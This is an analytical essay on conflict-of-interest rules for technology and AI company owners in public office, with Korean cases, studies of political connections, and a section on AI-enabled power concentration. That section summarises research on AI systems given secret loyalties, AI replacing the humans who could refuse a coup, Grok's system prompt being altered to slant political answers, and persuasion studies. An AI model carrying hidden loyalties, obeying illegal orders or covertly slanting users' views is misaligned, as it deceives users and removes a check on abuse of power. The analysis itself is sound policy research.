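In June 2025 South Korean President Lee Jae Myung chose Bae Kyung-hoon, the head of LG's AI research arm, as science minister, and Ha Jung-woo, who led an AI center at the internet company Naver, as his first senior secretary for AI (Ahn, 2025, *President Lee turns to technocrats as South Korea pushes for AI leadership*). Han Seong-sook, Naver's former chief executive, became minister for small businesses. She agreed to sell nearly 9,000 Naver shares worth 2.3 billion won ($1.7 million), along with her mother's shares in Samsung and Hyundai (The Korea Times,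 2025). By July 2026 she was prime minister (Ventura, 2026, *Former Tech CEO Named as South Korea’s 2nd Female PM*).

A strict rule did not keep experienced technology executives out of government, but they were managers who could sell their shares without giving up a company. Founders have found the rule harder to accept. Hwang Chul-joo, who founded a chip equipment maker, turned down a cabinet post in 2013 because he would have lost his shares. A Korean blind trust would not have helped him, because the trustee must sell the shares within 90 days, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Bravery to trade a district head job for stocks* (2024).

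### Ha Jung-woo's Upstage shares

In 2021, while Ha was at Naver, Upstage, a startup that builds AI models, gave him 10,000 shares at a nominal price for advising it on AI education. The shares were to vest in stages over six years, with none vesting before the end of the third. He started work for the president on June 15, 2025. On August 4 the science ministry chose five groups, including Upstage, Naver and LG, to build national AI models with state support, as reported in The Korea Times' *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project* (2025). A week later Ha returned 4,444 unvested shares to Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, for 100 won each. He put the other 5,556 into a blind trust.

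Ha's opponents concentrated on the price. Upstage's ordinary shares were trading privately at around 70,000 won, according to DigitalToday, so Ha had transferred shares worth about 311 million won for less than $300. A lawyer, Hong Jong-ki, suggested that Kim might be holding them for Ha until he left government. The company replied, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage*, that the contract required Ha to return the shares and allowed it to use them only for recruiting and paying staff. That answer is convincing, because startups often take back unearned shares at the original price and nobody has produced evidence of a secret deal.

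The timing is more troubling, because the president's AI secretary still owned shares in Upstage on the day the ministry chose it. The 5,556 shares he had earned were worth nearly 390 million won at the private trading price, about 13 times the legal limit. He had apparently not missed a deadline, because officials have two months to sell their shares or set up a trust. Jeon reported that a 2020 amendment bars officials who miss the deadline from related work. According to Son's *'Preventing the Second Yoon Je and Kim Jowon'*, another provision bars officials from such work while the committee is reviewing their shares. Neither provision seems to cover an official who is still within the two months and whose shares are not under review.

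Whether Ha influenced the choice is a separate question. The president's office has said that it does not intervene in individual ministry projects, The Asia Business Daily reported. In January 2026 the ministry dropped Naver, where Ha had spent years, because the company's model was not independent enough of foreign technology, according to *LG, SK, Upstage teams move to next round* (Yoo, 2026). That decision makes it seem less likely that officials were trying to please Ha. Upstage and LG, Bae's former employer, both advanced. The share law does not cover loyalty to a former employer, so a minister who has dealt with any shares has no further obligations under it.

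Upstage's other public money came from a state-backed growth fund. The fund approved the deal on April 30, 2026, and Upstage was to receive 560 billion won in all, according to The Asia Business Daily's *National Growth Fund Invests 560 Billion Won in 'Sovereign AI' Firm Upstage*. Ha left his post in April to run for parliament in Busan. Han Dong-hoon, an independent and former justice minister, made the shares a campaign issue, arguing that Upstage had won both the project and the money while Ha was in office, The Korea Times reported in *Upstage faces IPO uncertainty amid ex-presidential secretary's shareholding controversy*.

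The law can also undervalue shares in AI startups. Unless there has been a large enough recent sale, officials calculate the value of a private company's shares from its profits and assets. For a startup with losses, the result is usually 80 percent of its net assets per share. Suppose an official owns 1,000 shares in such a startup. Investors would pay 100,000 won for each share, but the company's net assets are only 20,000 won a share. Her stake is worth 100 million won, but the formula values it at 16 million, well under the limit.

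In April 2025, lawmaker Park Jiwon proposed extending the relevance review to foreign shares, which it did not cover at the time, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Overseas Stocks Held by High-Ranking Officials Should Undergo Job-Related Conflict Review*. An official drafting AI policy could therefore have had to sell Naver shares but been allowed to keep Nvidia shares. Outsiders cannot check the committee's reasoning because the ministry has refused to release its reviews of ministers' shares, The Asia Business Daily reported.

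### May voters choose an owner?

Voters in Guro, a district of Seoul, elected Moon Heon-il mayor in 2022. He had founded an engineering company with about 400 employees and owned 17 billion won ($12.5 million) of its shares. The committee decided that the shares conflicted with his duties and ordered him to put them in trust. He sued, lost twice and resigned in October 2024, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Lawsuit Defeat Related to Blank Trust of Shares in Moon Engineering*. The district had to pay for a new election.

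Moon had won by 8,000 votes, and opponents of such laws can reasonably ask why a committee's view of his shares should outweigh the voters' choice. Voters may see a business career as a qualification. Italians, Thais and Czechs all re-elected prime ministers who were well known to be wealthy. In a 1995 referendum, about 57 percent of Italian voters rejected a proposal to limit private owners to one national television channel, which would have forced Berlusconi to give up two. A ban on owners also depends on who enforces it, and in Thailand the people who gathered the evidence had their jobs because of a coup.

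The usual reply is that voters cannot judge interests they cannot see. The Thai example supports this only in part. Before the 2001 election, the country's anti-corruption commission accused Thaksin of hiding shares in the names of his household staff, and he still won easily. But voters could not know that he still owned the shares he had supposedly given to his family, which a court established only in 2010. Czech voters in 2025 knew about Agrofert but not what Babiš would do with it, because he announced the trust two months after the election.

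Even fully informed voters choose a person and a party for several years, and they cannot approve in advance decisions that nobody has thought of yet. The JoongAng editorial adds that Moon knew the rule when he ran. The law let him run and serve as long as he gave up the shares. This answers the democratic objection well for someone with a portfolio, because voters still get the person they chose. It is less satisfying for a founder who would lose his company for good, and for whom a duty to sell may work much like a ban. Voters might accept that outcome even for a mayor whose district regulates local businesses, and a prime minister has far more ways to help his own company.

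The objection also applies only to people whom voters choose. Voters in Busan had heard a great deal about Upstage by June 2026, and Ha lost to Han by 41.3 to 43.0 percent, according to Herald Business' *Han's dramatic victory in Buk-gu-gap seen as key to conservative revival*. It is unclear whether the shares made the difference. In August Ha returned to government in a minister-level post on the president's AI council, where he called for a review of the national model project, according to The Korea Times' *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* (2026). Less than two weeks earlier, the science ministry had again put Upstage through to the project's next round.

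## Whether companies gain when their people enter government

Rules that make officials sell their shares rest on the assumption that a company can gain when someone tied to it enters government. Economists and political scientists have tested that assumption, and their results range from very large gains in Thailand to none for American companies tied to Vice President Dick Cheney. The studies cover industries other than AI, and most of them measure what companies gained rather than what the public lost.

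### Candidates who barely won

To test whether companies gain from having someone in office, researchers compare companies whose candidates narrowly won with companies whose candidates narrowly lost. A candidate who wins by 50.5 to 49.5 percent probably differs little from one who loses by the same margin, because bad weather on election day could have reversed either result. Chance therefore largely decides which of these companies end up with a legislator. Comparing all companies with and without someone in office would be misleading, because a large, growing company can better afford to run a candidate and might do well afterward even if the candidate lost.

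Suppose that 50 company directors barely win seats and 50 others barely lose. Before the election, companies in both groups average 100 million rubles in annual revenue. Four years later, the losers' companies average 110 million and the winners' companies 176 million. The 10 percent growth that both groups share has nothing to do with holding office, but the seats are probably why the winners' companies now have 60 percent more revenue than the losers' (176 divided by 110 is 1.6).

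In *Businesspeople in Elected Office* (2017), the political scientist David Szakonyi studied 2,703 Russian companies whose directors or board members ran for regional parliaments. He found that winning a seat raised a company's revenue by about 60 percent over a term and its profit margin by about 15 percentage points. The winners' companies gained through better access to officials and won more state contracts. They did not borrow more or pay lower tax rates.

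The estimate rests on far fewer than 2,703 companies, because only about 87 were in races decided by less than two percentage points and about 206 in races decided by less than five. In the five-point group, the winners' companies seem to have started with only about a third of the losers' revenue. Szakonyi adjusted for starting revenue, and the difference may be chance, but small companies often grow faster than large ones. The ruling party, United Russia, also won fewer of the close races, so the results may not apply to its safe seats.

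Two of his other findings are relevant to US AI policy. The gains were larger in regions with more political competition, so competitive elections evidently do not stop legislators from helping their companies. The gains also shrank as more businesspeople won seats. When four or more competitors from the same industry had people in a parliament, he found no measurable gain in revenue, perhaps because rivals obstructed one another.

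### Thailand's ministers

In 2001 several of Thailand's richest families entered government together under Thaksin Shinawatra. In *Big Business Owners in Politics*, Bunkanwanicha and Wiwattanakantang (2008) studied 286 listed companies, including between 19 and 23 controlled by eight ministers' families. Investors valued these families' companies at about 0.9 times book value (the accounting value of the owners' stake) in the two years before the families had secure power, and at 3.1 times book value in the next two years. The companies' average share of their industries' sales rose from 26 to 38 percent, while the share of companies that belonged to no top business family fell.

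The timing of the gains suggests that investors were paying for political power. For the first year after the election campaign began, the ministers' companies did no better on the stock market than others. Thaksin was on trial for much of that time and could have lost his office. The court cleared him by eight votes to seven in August 2001. By November 2003 the ministers' companies had beaten the market by an average of 260 percentage points, compared with about 40 for the other companies.

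The researchers also used an event study, which compares the change in a company's share price with the change expected from the market's movement. If a company's shares usually rise 1 percent when the market rises 1 percent, but one day rise 4 percent instead, the extra 3 percentage points are the abnormal return. It is investors' estimate of what that day's news was worth to the company. The table shows abnormal returns over the three days around each of four announcements.

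| Announcement | Companies that stood to gain most | Companies without a minister's family |
|---|---|---|
| November 2001: a 25 percent limit on foreign ownership of telecom companies | +3.0% | −0.2% |
| April 2002: the broadcaster iTV says the government will soon cut its fees | +7.2% | −0.9% |
| January 2003: a telecom tax that raises costs for newcomers but not for existing companies | +4.7% | −1.0% |
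| November 2003: an eight-year tax holiday for Thaksin's satellite company | +12.8% | −2.3% |

Other companies' shares fell each time, so investors may have expected some of the gain to come at those companies' expense. However, the researchers chose announcements that looked favorable to the ministers' companies, so the results cannot show how often the government decided against them. The long-run figures come from a few families in one unusual government, and a few shares with very large gains can dominate an average. Without the four companies that Thaksin's family controlled, the increase in valuation was about a third smaller. The study is strong evidence that owners in office helped their companies, but it is less reliable on how much they helped.

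### American executives who win elections

The gains in the United States are much smaller. In *Executives in Politics*, Babenko, Fedaseyeu and Zhang examined companies whose executives won federal elections, mostly for Congress. The companies' shares had an abnormal return of 1.4 percent within three days, worth about $200 million to the average company in the sample.

Shares in competing companies rose too, so investors seem to have expected policies that would help a whole industry, which a legislator can provide more easily than a contract for one company. But an election also decides which party holds a seat, and investors may have welcomed a business-friendly politician without expecting any favors from her.

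### Ties that are not ownership

Many officials have ties to companies they do not own. In *Politically Connected Firms* (2006), the economist Mara Faccio looked in 47 countries for companies whose controlling shareholders or top officers were connected to the national parliament or government. She found that a company's value rose significantly when a new connection was announced.

*Politically connected firms* (Faccio, 2002), an earlier draft that covered 42 countries, gives more detail. In that sample, only companies in highly corrupt countries gained value. Companies benefited more from a connection through an owner than through a director, and more from a minister than from a member of parliament. The main difficulty with this evidence is that companies and politicians choose when to form connections. A company may attract a politician to its board because its prospects are already improving,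 and investors would then be reacting to both the appointment and the improving prospects.

Studying a leader's sudden illness avoids that problem, because nobody chooses the illness. A *survey paper on corruption* (2012) describes how the economist Raymond Fisman used news about the health of Suharto, Indonesia's longtime ruler, to estimate what ties to him were worth to companies. For the most connected companies, he estimated that these ties made up about 23 percent of their value.

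Fisman and four colleagues then tried the same approach on Cheney, who had a history of heart attacks and had run the oil services company Halliburton. *Estimating the value of connections to Vice-President Cheney* identified connected companies through links between corporate boards and found that their shares did not react when Cheney had a heart attack. According to *The Value of Connections to Dick Cheney* (2008), a summary of the working paper, the researchers also looked at his selection as George W. Bush's running mate, Bush's changing chances of winning in 2000 and the likelihood of war in Iraq. They again put the value of the ties at zero.

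*The Value of Connections in Turbulent Times* (Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, 2016) found the opposite during the financial crisis. In November 2008 the press reported that President-elect Barack Obama would choose Timothy Geithner, the head of the New York Federal Reserve, as Treasury secretary. Financial companies with personal connections to Geithner had abnormal returns of about 6 percent after the first full trading day and about 12 percent after ten. Their shares did unusually badly when news broke that his tax problems might prevent his confirmation, which makes it more likely that investors were reacting to Geithner himself.

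The size of the effect is less certain. In a 2013 draft, Acemoglu and colleagues put the ten-day figure at around 15 percent. Their measures of connection included having headquarters in New York, executives who had met Geithner, and executives who had served with him on nonprofit boards. The big New York banks were also among those with most to gain from a rescue, so their shares might have risen on the appointment of anyone likely to arrange one. The researchers compared them with similar financial companies, but few companies closely resembled the largest banks.

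### Why the American results differ

The best explanation is how much freedom the official had to help particular companies. In late 2008 the Treasury was deciding which banks to save and on what terms, with few rules and little time. A vice president has hardly any formal power over individual companies, and in normal times Congress, the courts and procurement rules limit what other officials can do for them. Acemoglu and his colleagues similarly conclude that connections can matter greatly even in a country with strong institutions, "at least during a time of acute financial crisis and heightened policy discretion."

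Investors also learned more from some of these events than from others. Suppose ties to Cheney were worth 5 percent of a company's value and a heart attack raised the chance of his leaving office by 10 percentage points. The company's shares should then have fallen by only half a percent, which is hard to detect among ordinary daily changes. Choosing a Treasury secretary changes that person's odds of holding office by much more. This weakens the evidence from the heart attacks, but it does not explain why Cheney's selection as running mate also had no effect.

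Lesser forms of access seem to have a small value. Research by Jeffrey Brown and Jiekun Huang, summarized by the Cato Institute, found that companies' shares returned about 0.9 percent more than expected over the 51 trading days around an executive's meeting at the White House. Most of the gain was linked to meetings with the president and his top aides, and there was no gain around canceled visits. This suggests that the meetings themselves mattered, but a company whose prospects are improving may also be more likely to get a meeting and keep it.

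Secret political giving may also be valuable to companies. *Going Dark* (Guedhami, Knill and colleagues, 2025) used three leaks of donor lists from "dark money" groups. After the leaks, the exposed companies' market value relative to the cost of their assets rose by an average of 3.7 percent, compared with similar companies that had disclosed no contributions. Investors apparently saw the hidden ties as an asset. But the companies chose to give, and no comparison can fully account for how they differed from companies that did not.

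### Musk and the second Trump administration

Much of the evidence people cite about 2025 is weaker than these studies. Elon Musk's stake in Tesla gained $109 billion between Election Day and the end of 2024, according to EMEA Tribune's *Elon Musk’s Trump windfall*. That figure isn't adjusted for the rise in the general market, although the market rose far too little to explain it. Good Morning America pointed out that Tesla's shares had climbed even though Trump had promised to end the subsidy for buyers of electric cars. But over eight weeks a share price also reflects everything else investors learn about a company, so nobody can say how much of the $109 billion came from Musk's closeness to Trump.

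An event study of the whole market gives a better idea of what Trump's victory was worth to companies on his side. In *How CEO donations drive stock prices*, Koch and Schiereck found that in the days after the election, companies in the Russell 3000, which covers nearly the entire American stock market, had abnormal returns 3.5 percentage points higher if their chief executives leaned Republican rather than Democratic. But oil companies are more likely than solar companies to have Republican chief executives, and Trump's energy policies would help oil companies whoever ran them. The gap therefore includes the value of his policies as well as any value of being on good terms with him.

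Donors to Trump's inauguration have attracted similar suspicion. Truthout's *Trump Drops or Pauses Cases Against 17 Corporations That Funded His Inauguration* reports Public Citizen's finding that companies facing federal investigations or lawsuits gave a combined $50 million to the event. The administration then dropped or paused cases against at least 17 corporate donors. As with the stalled cases against Musk's companies, this count proves little without a comparison to the share of cases dropped against companies that gave nothing.

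An owner's politics can also drive customers away. Economists at Yale compared Tesla's sales in American counties with different shares of Democratic and Republican voters. They estimated that Musk's political activity reduced the company's US sales by 1 million to 1.26 million vehicles from October 2022 to April 2025, and that sales would otherwise have been 67 to 83 percent higher, as reported in *Elon Musk’s politics cost his firm Tesla more than one million EV*. Musk worked for the government for only about three months of that period, so the loss is mostly due to his partisanship rather than his job at DOGE. Still, an owner's move into politics can raise a company's share price while hurting its business.

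### What this evidence can say about AI companies

Researchers can't do an event study without a share price, and many of the companies in this debate had none when their people entered government. xAI was private throughout Musk's months in the White House, and investors valued it only when it raised money or merged. Its valuation tripled while it was releasing new models and investors were becoming keener on AI companies generally, so nobody can isolate the effect of Musk's position. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has been publicly traded since June 2026, but its share price also depends on rockets and satellites.

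Google, Meta and Nvidia do have daily share prices, but the companies are so large that a government favor can be too small to noticeably move them. If a company worth $2 trillion wins a $200 million contract that is pure profit, its value should rise by 0.01 percent. Its shares often move 1 percent in a day for no clear reason. An event study could detect the effect of a major change in chip export rules on Nvidia, but not the effect of an ordinary government contract on Google. An official could therefore have done the company favors even if a study finds no reaction in its share price.

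Counting contracts avoids this problem, but government spending on AI would have grown even without political connections, because the products have improved and agencies want them. To find out whether connections helped, researchers would have to compare connected companies with similar unconnected ones, and hardly any frontier AI companies are unconnected. Meta and Google have people on the president's science council, OpenAI's president is a major donor, xAI belongs to Musk, and Anthropic has hired former officials and funded a political group.

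The close-election method is even less usable, because it needs many candidates, and no owner of a frontier AI company has yet won a contested election. Business owners in general run for office surprisingly often. Kalyanpur, who has reviewed this literature, cites a finding that 11.7 percent of the world's billionaires have held or sought formal political office. But frontier AI companies have so few owners that even that rate would yield only a handful of cases.

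Of the American studies, the one on Geithner is probably the best guide to AI. Officials now make many decisions about AI under few detailed laws, as the Treasury did with banks in 2008. The Super Intelligence Force relies on voluntary cooperation, and two of its leaders can also investigate the companies or buy from them. Connections to such officials are likely to be worth more than connections to Cheney were. The Geithner study can't be used to estimate how much they are worth, though, because the banks were struggling to survive in 2008 and the leading AI companies are not.

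However, Szakonyi's result on competitors suggests that the largest companies' advantages over one another may mostly cancel out if all of them have someone with access to the government. They could still gain at the expense of startups with no access. The rise in competitors' share prices after American elections suggests they could also gain by getting rules that suit the whole industry.

### A company's gain and the public's loss

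Even a reliable estimate of a company's gain would not show whether the public was worse off. Suppose an agency pays $100 million for an AI system that costs the company $80 million to provide, so the company gains $20 million. The public loses $10 million if the system is worth $90 million to the agency, but gains $30 million if it is worth $130 million, although it might have gained more if the agency had bought from a competitor. An event study would produce the same estimate in both cases because it measures only the company's gain.

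A few studies examine wider effects, and most of their findings are discouraging. In *Differences between Politically Connected and Nonconnected Firms*, Faccio (2010) found that connected companies had larger market shares but worse accounting results than others. When companies win business for reasons other than performance, customers are likely to pay more or get less. Connected companies may also have sought political help because they were already weaker.

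Political connections can cost taxpayers more directly when governments bail companies out. Faccio, Masulis and McConnell (2006), in *Political Connections and Corporate Bailouts*, studied 450 connected companies in 35 countries and found that governments were significantly more likely to bail out these companies than similar ones without connections. Among the bailed-out companies, the connected ones performed worse afterward. Governments therefore seem to have rescued some companies because of their connections rather than their prospects.

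The Russian evidence is the most useful here because Shelton and Tuzova applied the close-election method to productivity, which is closer to the public interest than revenue is. They used data on about 60,000 companies a year from 2003 to 2011. Companies whose people narrowly won seats became less productive than companies whose people narrowly lost. Together with Szakonyi's results, this suggests that a seat in a regional parliament brought a company more business without making it any better at its work.

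## Whether AI makes the danger different in kind

The studies of connected companies measured gains in money, and the owner of a bank or an oil company could make the same kind of gain. Some researchers think AI could also become a source of political power in itself, which would make the owner of a frontier AI company more dangerous in public office than other owners. The argument has four premises:

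1. A few people control AI systems that governments increasingly depend on.
2. Public office would give such a person influence over the bodies that are meant to keep him in check.
3. People who wanted to abuse power have always needed many others to cooperate, and capable AI could replace those others.
4. Conflict-of-interest rules deal with money, not with this kind of power.

If all four are true, owners of frontier AI companies need stricter limits in public office than other business owners do.

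The fullest account of the danger is *AI-Enabled Coups*, which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought published in April 2025. They start from the fact that nobody can seize a country alone. Soldiers, officials and technicians have to carry out the orders, and they can refuse, stall or tell the press. When South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law in December 2024, many of the soldiers he sent to parliament held back, and the members who got inside voted within hours to end it. Davidson and his colleagues describe three ways in which AI could weaken this protection:

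- A leader could replace staff in the army or the civil service with AI systems that obey him personally.
- Someone who helps build an AI system could give it a secret loyalty, so that it works normally for its users but favors him when it matters.
- A small group could have sole use of systems far more capable than anyone else's.

The paper is about future systems that outperform human experts in fields such as military strategy, and it discusses the dangers posed by presidents and generals as well as company executives. Most of its recommendations concern how companies and governments should control the systems. The conclusion about owners in public office goes beyond these recommendations, so it needs separate support.

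### How much governments depend on a few companies

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes an oligopoly in which five companies control the models that other AI products are built on. The number is debatable because some quite capable models are free to download, but only a few companies build the best ones. Some of their executives are uncomfortable with this. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told an interviewer that power had concentrated "almost overnight, almost by accident," according to Fortune (2026). In an essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he named AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments and warned that they could use their products to "brainwash" their users. Chief executives rarely say such things about their own industry, though these warnings also suit Anthropic's image as a careful company.

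The evidence that governments depend on these companies is weaker. In early 2026, President Trump was able to tell agencies to drop Anthropic's products because its competitors sold similar ones. The government seems to depend on the industry, but not yet on any single company in it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) explains how that could change without anyone planning it. A company might keep its most advanced systems for internal use, and a government might come to rely on them for critical strategic work. If no competitor had anything as good, the government could no longer drop that company.

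### Influence over the people who do the checking

The second premise has the most evidence, nearly all of it from outside AI. Business owners who became prime ministers in Thailand, Italy and the Czech Republic all had some power over decisions that affected their companies. Elon Musk had open cases before several of the agencies that DOGE was cutting.

The bodies that oversee AI companies are also easier to weaken than most. The federal center that tests new models relies on the companies' cooperation, and the Super Intelligence Force has no statutory powers. An owner in a senior post could therefore undo much of the present oversight without asking Congress to change a law. *Extreme power concentration*, published by 80,000 Hours, a group that gives career advice on global problems, makes the broader point that people in authority might remove safeguards that become inconvenient.

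An AI company owner who took public office could end up overseeing his own regulator, as would an airline owner who became transportation secretary. This conflict is a good reason to apply ordinary conflict-of-interest rules to AI owners, but it doesn't explain why they would need stricter ones.

### Doing without other people's help

Only the third premise would make AI different. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that even dictators currently have to rely on other people, and suggests that automated armies could make coups more likely. According to Qureshi, Hadshar doubts that checks and balances developed over centuries, at human speed, will work against someone with a vast AI workforce.

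AI could make an illegal plan easier to keep secret even if it replaced only some of the people needed to carry it out. Suppose an official wants to carry out such a plan, and each person he involves has a 1 percent chance of exposing it. If he needs 1,000 people, the plan is almost certain to come out. If AI does most of the work and he needs only 20, he has an 82 percent chance of keeping it secret. This assumes that people decide independently and that the AI never refuses an illegal order or leaves records that someone else can read. Companies can build AI that refuses illegal orders and keeps such records, so the risk depends heavily on who decides how the AI behaves.

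A few people may gain control of a country without a coup. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar imagined an America that still holds elections, where the candidate who offers the most material benefits wins. People go along with this because they are getting richer, while a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment and shapes what everyone else believes.

Nothing like this has happened yet. Hadshar acknowledges that power is still fairly widely spread, with no company earning even 1 percent of world GDP. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that concentrated power does not by itself lead to catastrophe. Anyone who predicts one has to explain why the usual ways of correcting abuses would fail. For an owner in office, this includes why Congress, the courts, his employees and rival companies could not stop him.

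The usual answer is that the owner's AI would be too fast and too capable for judges, journalists and opposition parties, which assumes that their AI would be much worse. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes how that gap could open. Suppose one company is a year ahead of another on the same path. If AI capability doubles every year, the leader's AI is always twice as capable as its rival's. If capability instead doubles in the first year, quadruples in the second and grows eightfold in the third, the leader's advantage grows from two times to eight. A large gap therefore depends on progress speeding up and on the leader keeping its methods to itself. If either assumption is wrong, the judges, journalists and opposition parties will have AI nearly as good as the owner's.

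### Grok's instructions

Evidence already exists about one kind of power, influence over public opinion. A newspaper owner who wants slanted coverage needs editors and reporters to produce it, and some will refuse. A chatbot's owner needs far less help, because changing a sentence in the system prompt can change millions of answers. The system prompt is a set of written instructions from the company that begins each conversation and that users normally don't see.

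xAI changed Grok's system prompt several times in 2025:

| Date | Change to the instructions | What Grok did |
|---|---|---|
| May 14 | An employee told it to give a particular answer on a political topic | Brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations |
| Early July | Assume that opinions from the media are biased, and don't avoid "politically incorrect" claims that have evidence behind them | Praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" |
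| July 11 | Be more independent, and don't blindly trust the mainstream media | Called the idea of unlimited genders "subjective fluff," days after endorsing it |

The May change came while Musk was still working at the White House, two days after the administration admitted its first group of white South African refugees. Musk had made similar claims about South Africa, but there is no evidence that he ordered the change. IT-Online reported that xAI called it unauthorized and said it had "violated xAI's internal policies and core values." Whoever made it bypassed the company's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. If that is right, one employee could change what Grok told the public about politics without a colleague's approval.

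Musk had a clearer connection to the July changes, which came after he left the government. In June he complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media" when it told a user that right-wing violence tended to be deadlier, and he promised to fix it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, thought it was unclear whether Musk was behind the new instructions, but they closely matched his complaint.

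To measure the effect, The New York Times recreated earlier versions of Grok from their dated instructions and asked each one the same 41 political questions. By July 11, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to the passage quoted by FlowingData (2025). The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that a version xAI sold to businesses without these instructions gave more neutral answers, so the instructions seem to have caused the shift. They were also a crude tool, since xAI had to apologize for the Hitler posts and withdraw the wording that led to them.

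In the same month, users noticed that Grok 4 was looking up Musk's opinions before it answered controversial questions. According to The Decoder (2025), xAI explained that when users asked the model what it thought, it inferred that it should agree with xAI or Musk. xAI then instructed the model to rely on its own analysis. This was a mild form of loyalty to an owner, and if xAI's explanation is true, nobody intended it.

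Outsiders could follow most of these changes because xAI had started publishing its instructions after the May incident. But the wording can be misleading. *Don't Change My View* (2025) reprints instructions for Grok 4 to take a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint" on certain political questions, wording that any company could have used. A company can also build a slant into a model during training, which leaves no instructions to read.

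More recent tests have examined the answers instead. For *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six companies' systems, in which the user revealed a political identity before asking about a political topic. On abortion, Grok moved toward the views of conservative users but gave liberals centrist answers, whereas an earlier version had accommodated both groups. Other systems also treated users unequally. Anthropic's Claude gave strongly conservative users an answer 35 percent of the time and almost never gave one to anyone else, though it did not take the conservatives' side. Unequal treatment alone is therefore poor evidence that an owner's politics caused it.

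*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) comes closest to testing whether Musk's AI helps his political allies. It compares biographies of 1,614 American politicians in Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that Grok writes, with their Wikipedia biographies. About nine in ten Republicans' Grokipedia biographies read as if a more conservative author had written them, compared with about half of the Democrats'. The most liberal politicians' biographies read as further left than on Wikipedia, so Grokipedia exaggerates differences in both directions. Republicans in races where Musk's super PAC had spent at least $100,000 were treated about the same as other Republicans in contested races. That comparison covered only 58 people, so it could have missed a small difference in treatment but probably not a large one.

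### How well chatbots persuade

A slanted answer matters only if people believe it. Two large studies, published in *Science* and *Nature* in December 2025, tested how much a chatbot can change people's political opinions when it is set up to do so.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Conversations lasted about nine minutes on average. One version of OpenAI's GPT-4o shifted people's agreement with a political statement by nearly 12 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no such conversation, and Grok-3 shifted it by 9. In a follow-up with an earlier group, roughly 40 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. The researchers estimated that a chatbot designed to be as persuasive as possible would shift opinions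 by about 16 points, but nearly 30 percent of its factual claims would be inaccurate.

Training after the initial stage had a large effect on how persuasive a model was. Two versions of GPT-4o that were the same size differed by 3.5 points, slightly more than the researchers expected to gain from a hundred times as much computing power. The people who decide how a company trains its models therefore have a useful political tool. But others can build one too. A small, free model became at least as persuasive as the older of the two GPT-4o versions once the researchers added a system that picked its most convincing replies.

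Before the 2024 presidential election, 2,306 Americans in the *Nature* study talked to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, according to Nature Asia's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2025). *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that support for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale and that about a third of the effect lasted a month. Bailey and Torres (2025) report that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points toward Harris, roughly four times the effect of a typical political ad. A shift of this size may not change a vote, since someone whose support for Harris rises from 20 to 24 will still vote for Trump.

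*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) later found AI more persuasive than a group of elite debaters that included four world champions. But the people in the 2025 experiments had agreed to discuss politics, and those in the *Nature* study knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them. Outside an experiment, few people argue about tax policy with a chatbot for nine minutes, and people also hear from friends, opponents and the news. A subtle slant in everyday answers might persuade people less than open argument because it is weaker, or more because they are not on guard against it, but neither study tested this.

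### X's feed

Musk also owns X, where an algorithm chooses which posts most users see. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid 4,965 American users in the summer of 2023 to use either the algorithm's feed or a chronological one for seven weeks.

The people who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm moved to the right on several issues. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely than those who stayed on the chronological feed to prioritize issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Trump unacceptable. Their party loyalties did not change. The algorithm showed people about 20 percent more conservative posts and 58 percent fewer posts from news organizations.

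Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, probably because the algorithm had already led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing in the chronological feed. An earlier study of Facebook and Instagram found no political effect from turning their algorithms off. This result suggests that the earlier study may have missed an effect of turning them on.

The experiment is good evidence that the owner of a feed could influence opinion, but it doesn't show that Musk had set out to do so. It ran after he bought Twitter but about a year before he endorsed Trump, and earlier research had found that Twitter's algorithm already favored right-wing posts in 2016.

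### What this shows about an owner in office

None of these studies examined an owner using public office and an AI product together. The best evidence from a similar case comes from Italian television. The economists Ruben Durante and Brian Knight found in 2012 that news on the main public channel moved to the right after Silvio Berlusconi returned to power in 2001. Office had given him influence over the state broadcaster in addition to the channels he already owned. Some left-wing viewers switched to another public channel that suited them better, which limited the effect.

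People can switch chatbots too, and owning one has not made Musk good at winning elections. Republicans lost both chambers of Congress in 2026 despite his record spending and his ownership of X and Grok, though they might have lost more seats without him.

An owner can also do most of this without holding office. Office would mainly give him power over anyone who might investigate him, and possibly access to government data about the people he wants to persuade. The data may matter less than many people fear, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that tailoring arguments to individuals added less than one point.

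### Do the rules cover only money?

Suppose a cabinet secretary told his AI company to make its chatbot praise his policies. If this had no predictable effect on his wealth, the criminal conflict-of-interest ban would not cover it. The Hatch Act, which limits federal employees' political activity, would bar him from using his official authority to affect an election, but it covers part-time officials only while doing government work. Timoneda points out that no outside body currently checks the political content of AI systems' answers.

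So the fourth premise is true of conflict-of-interest law as written. But if the secretary had to sell his shares, he would usually also lose the votes that give him formal control of the chatbot. The law leaves a wider gap for people such as Anthropic's founders, who can keep control with little money at stake.

### Competition, coercion and older industries

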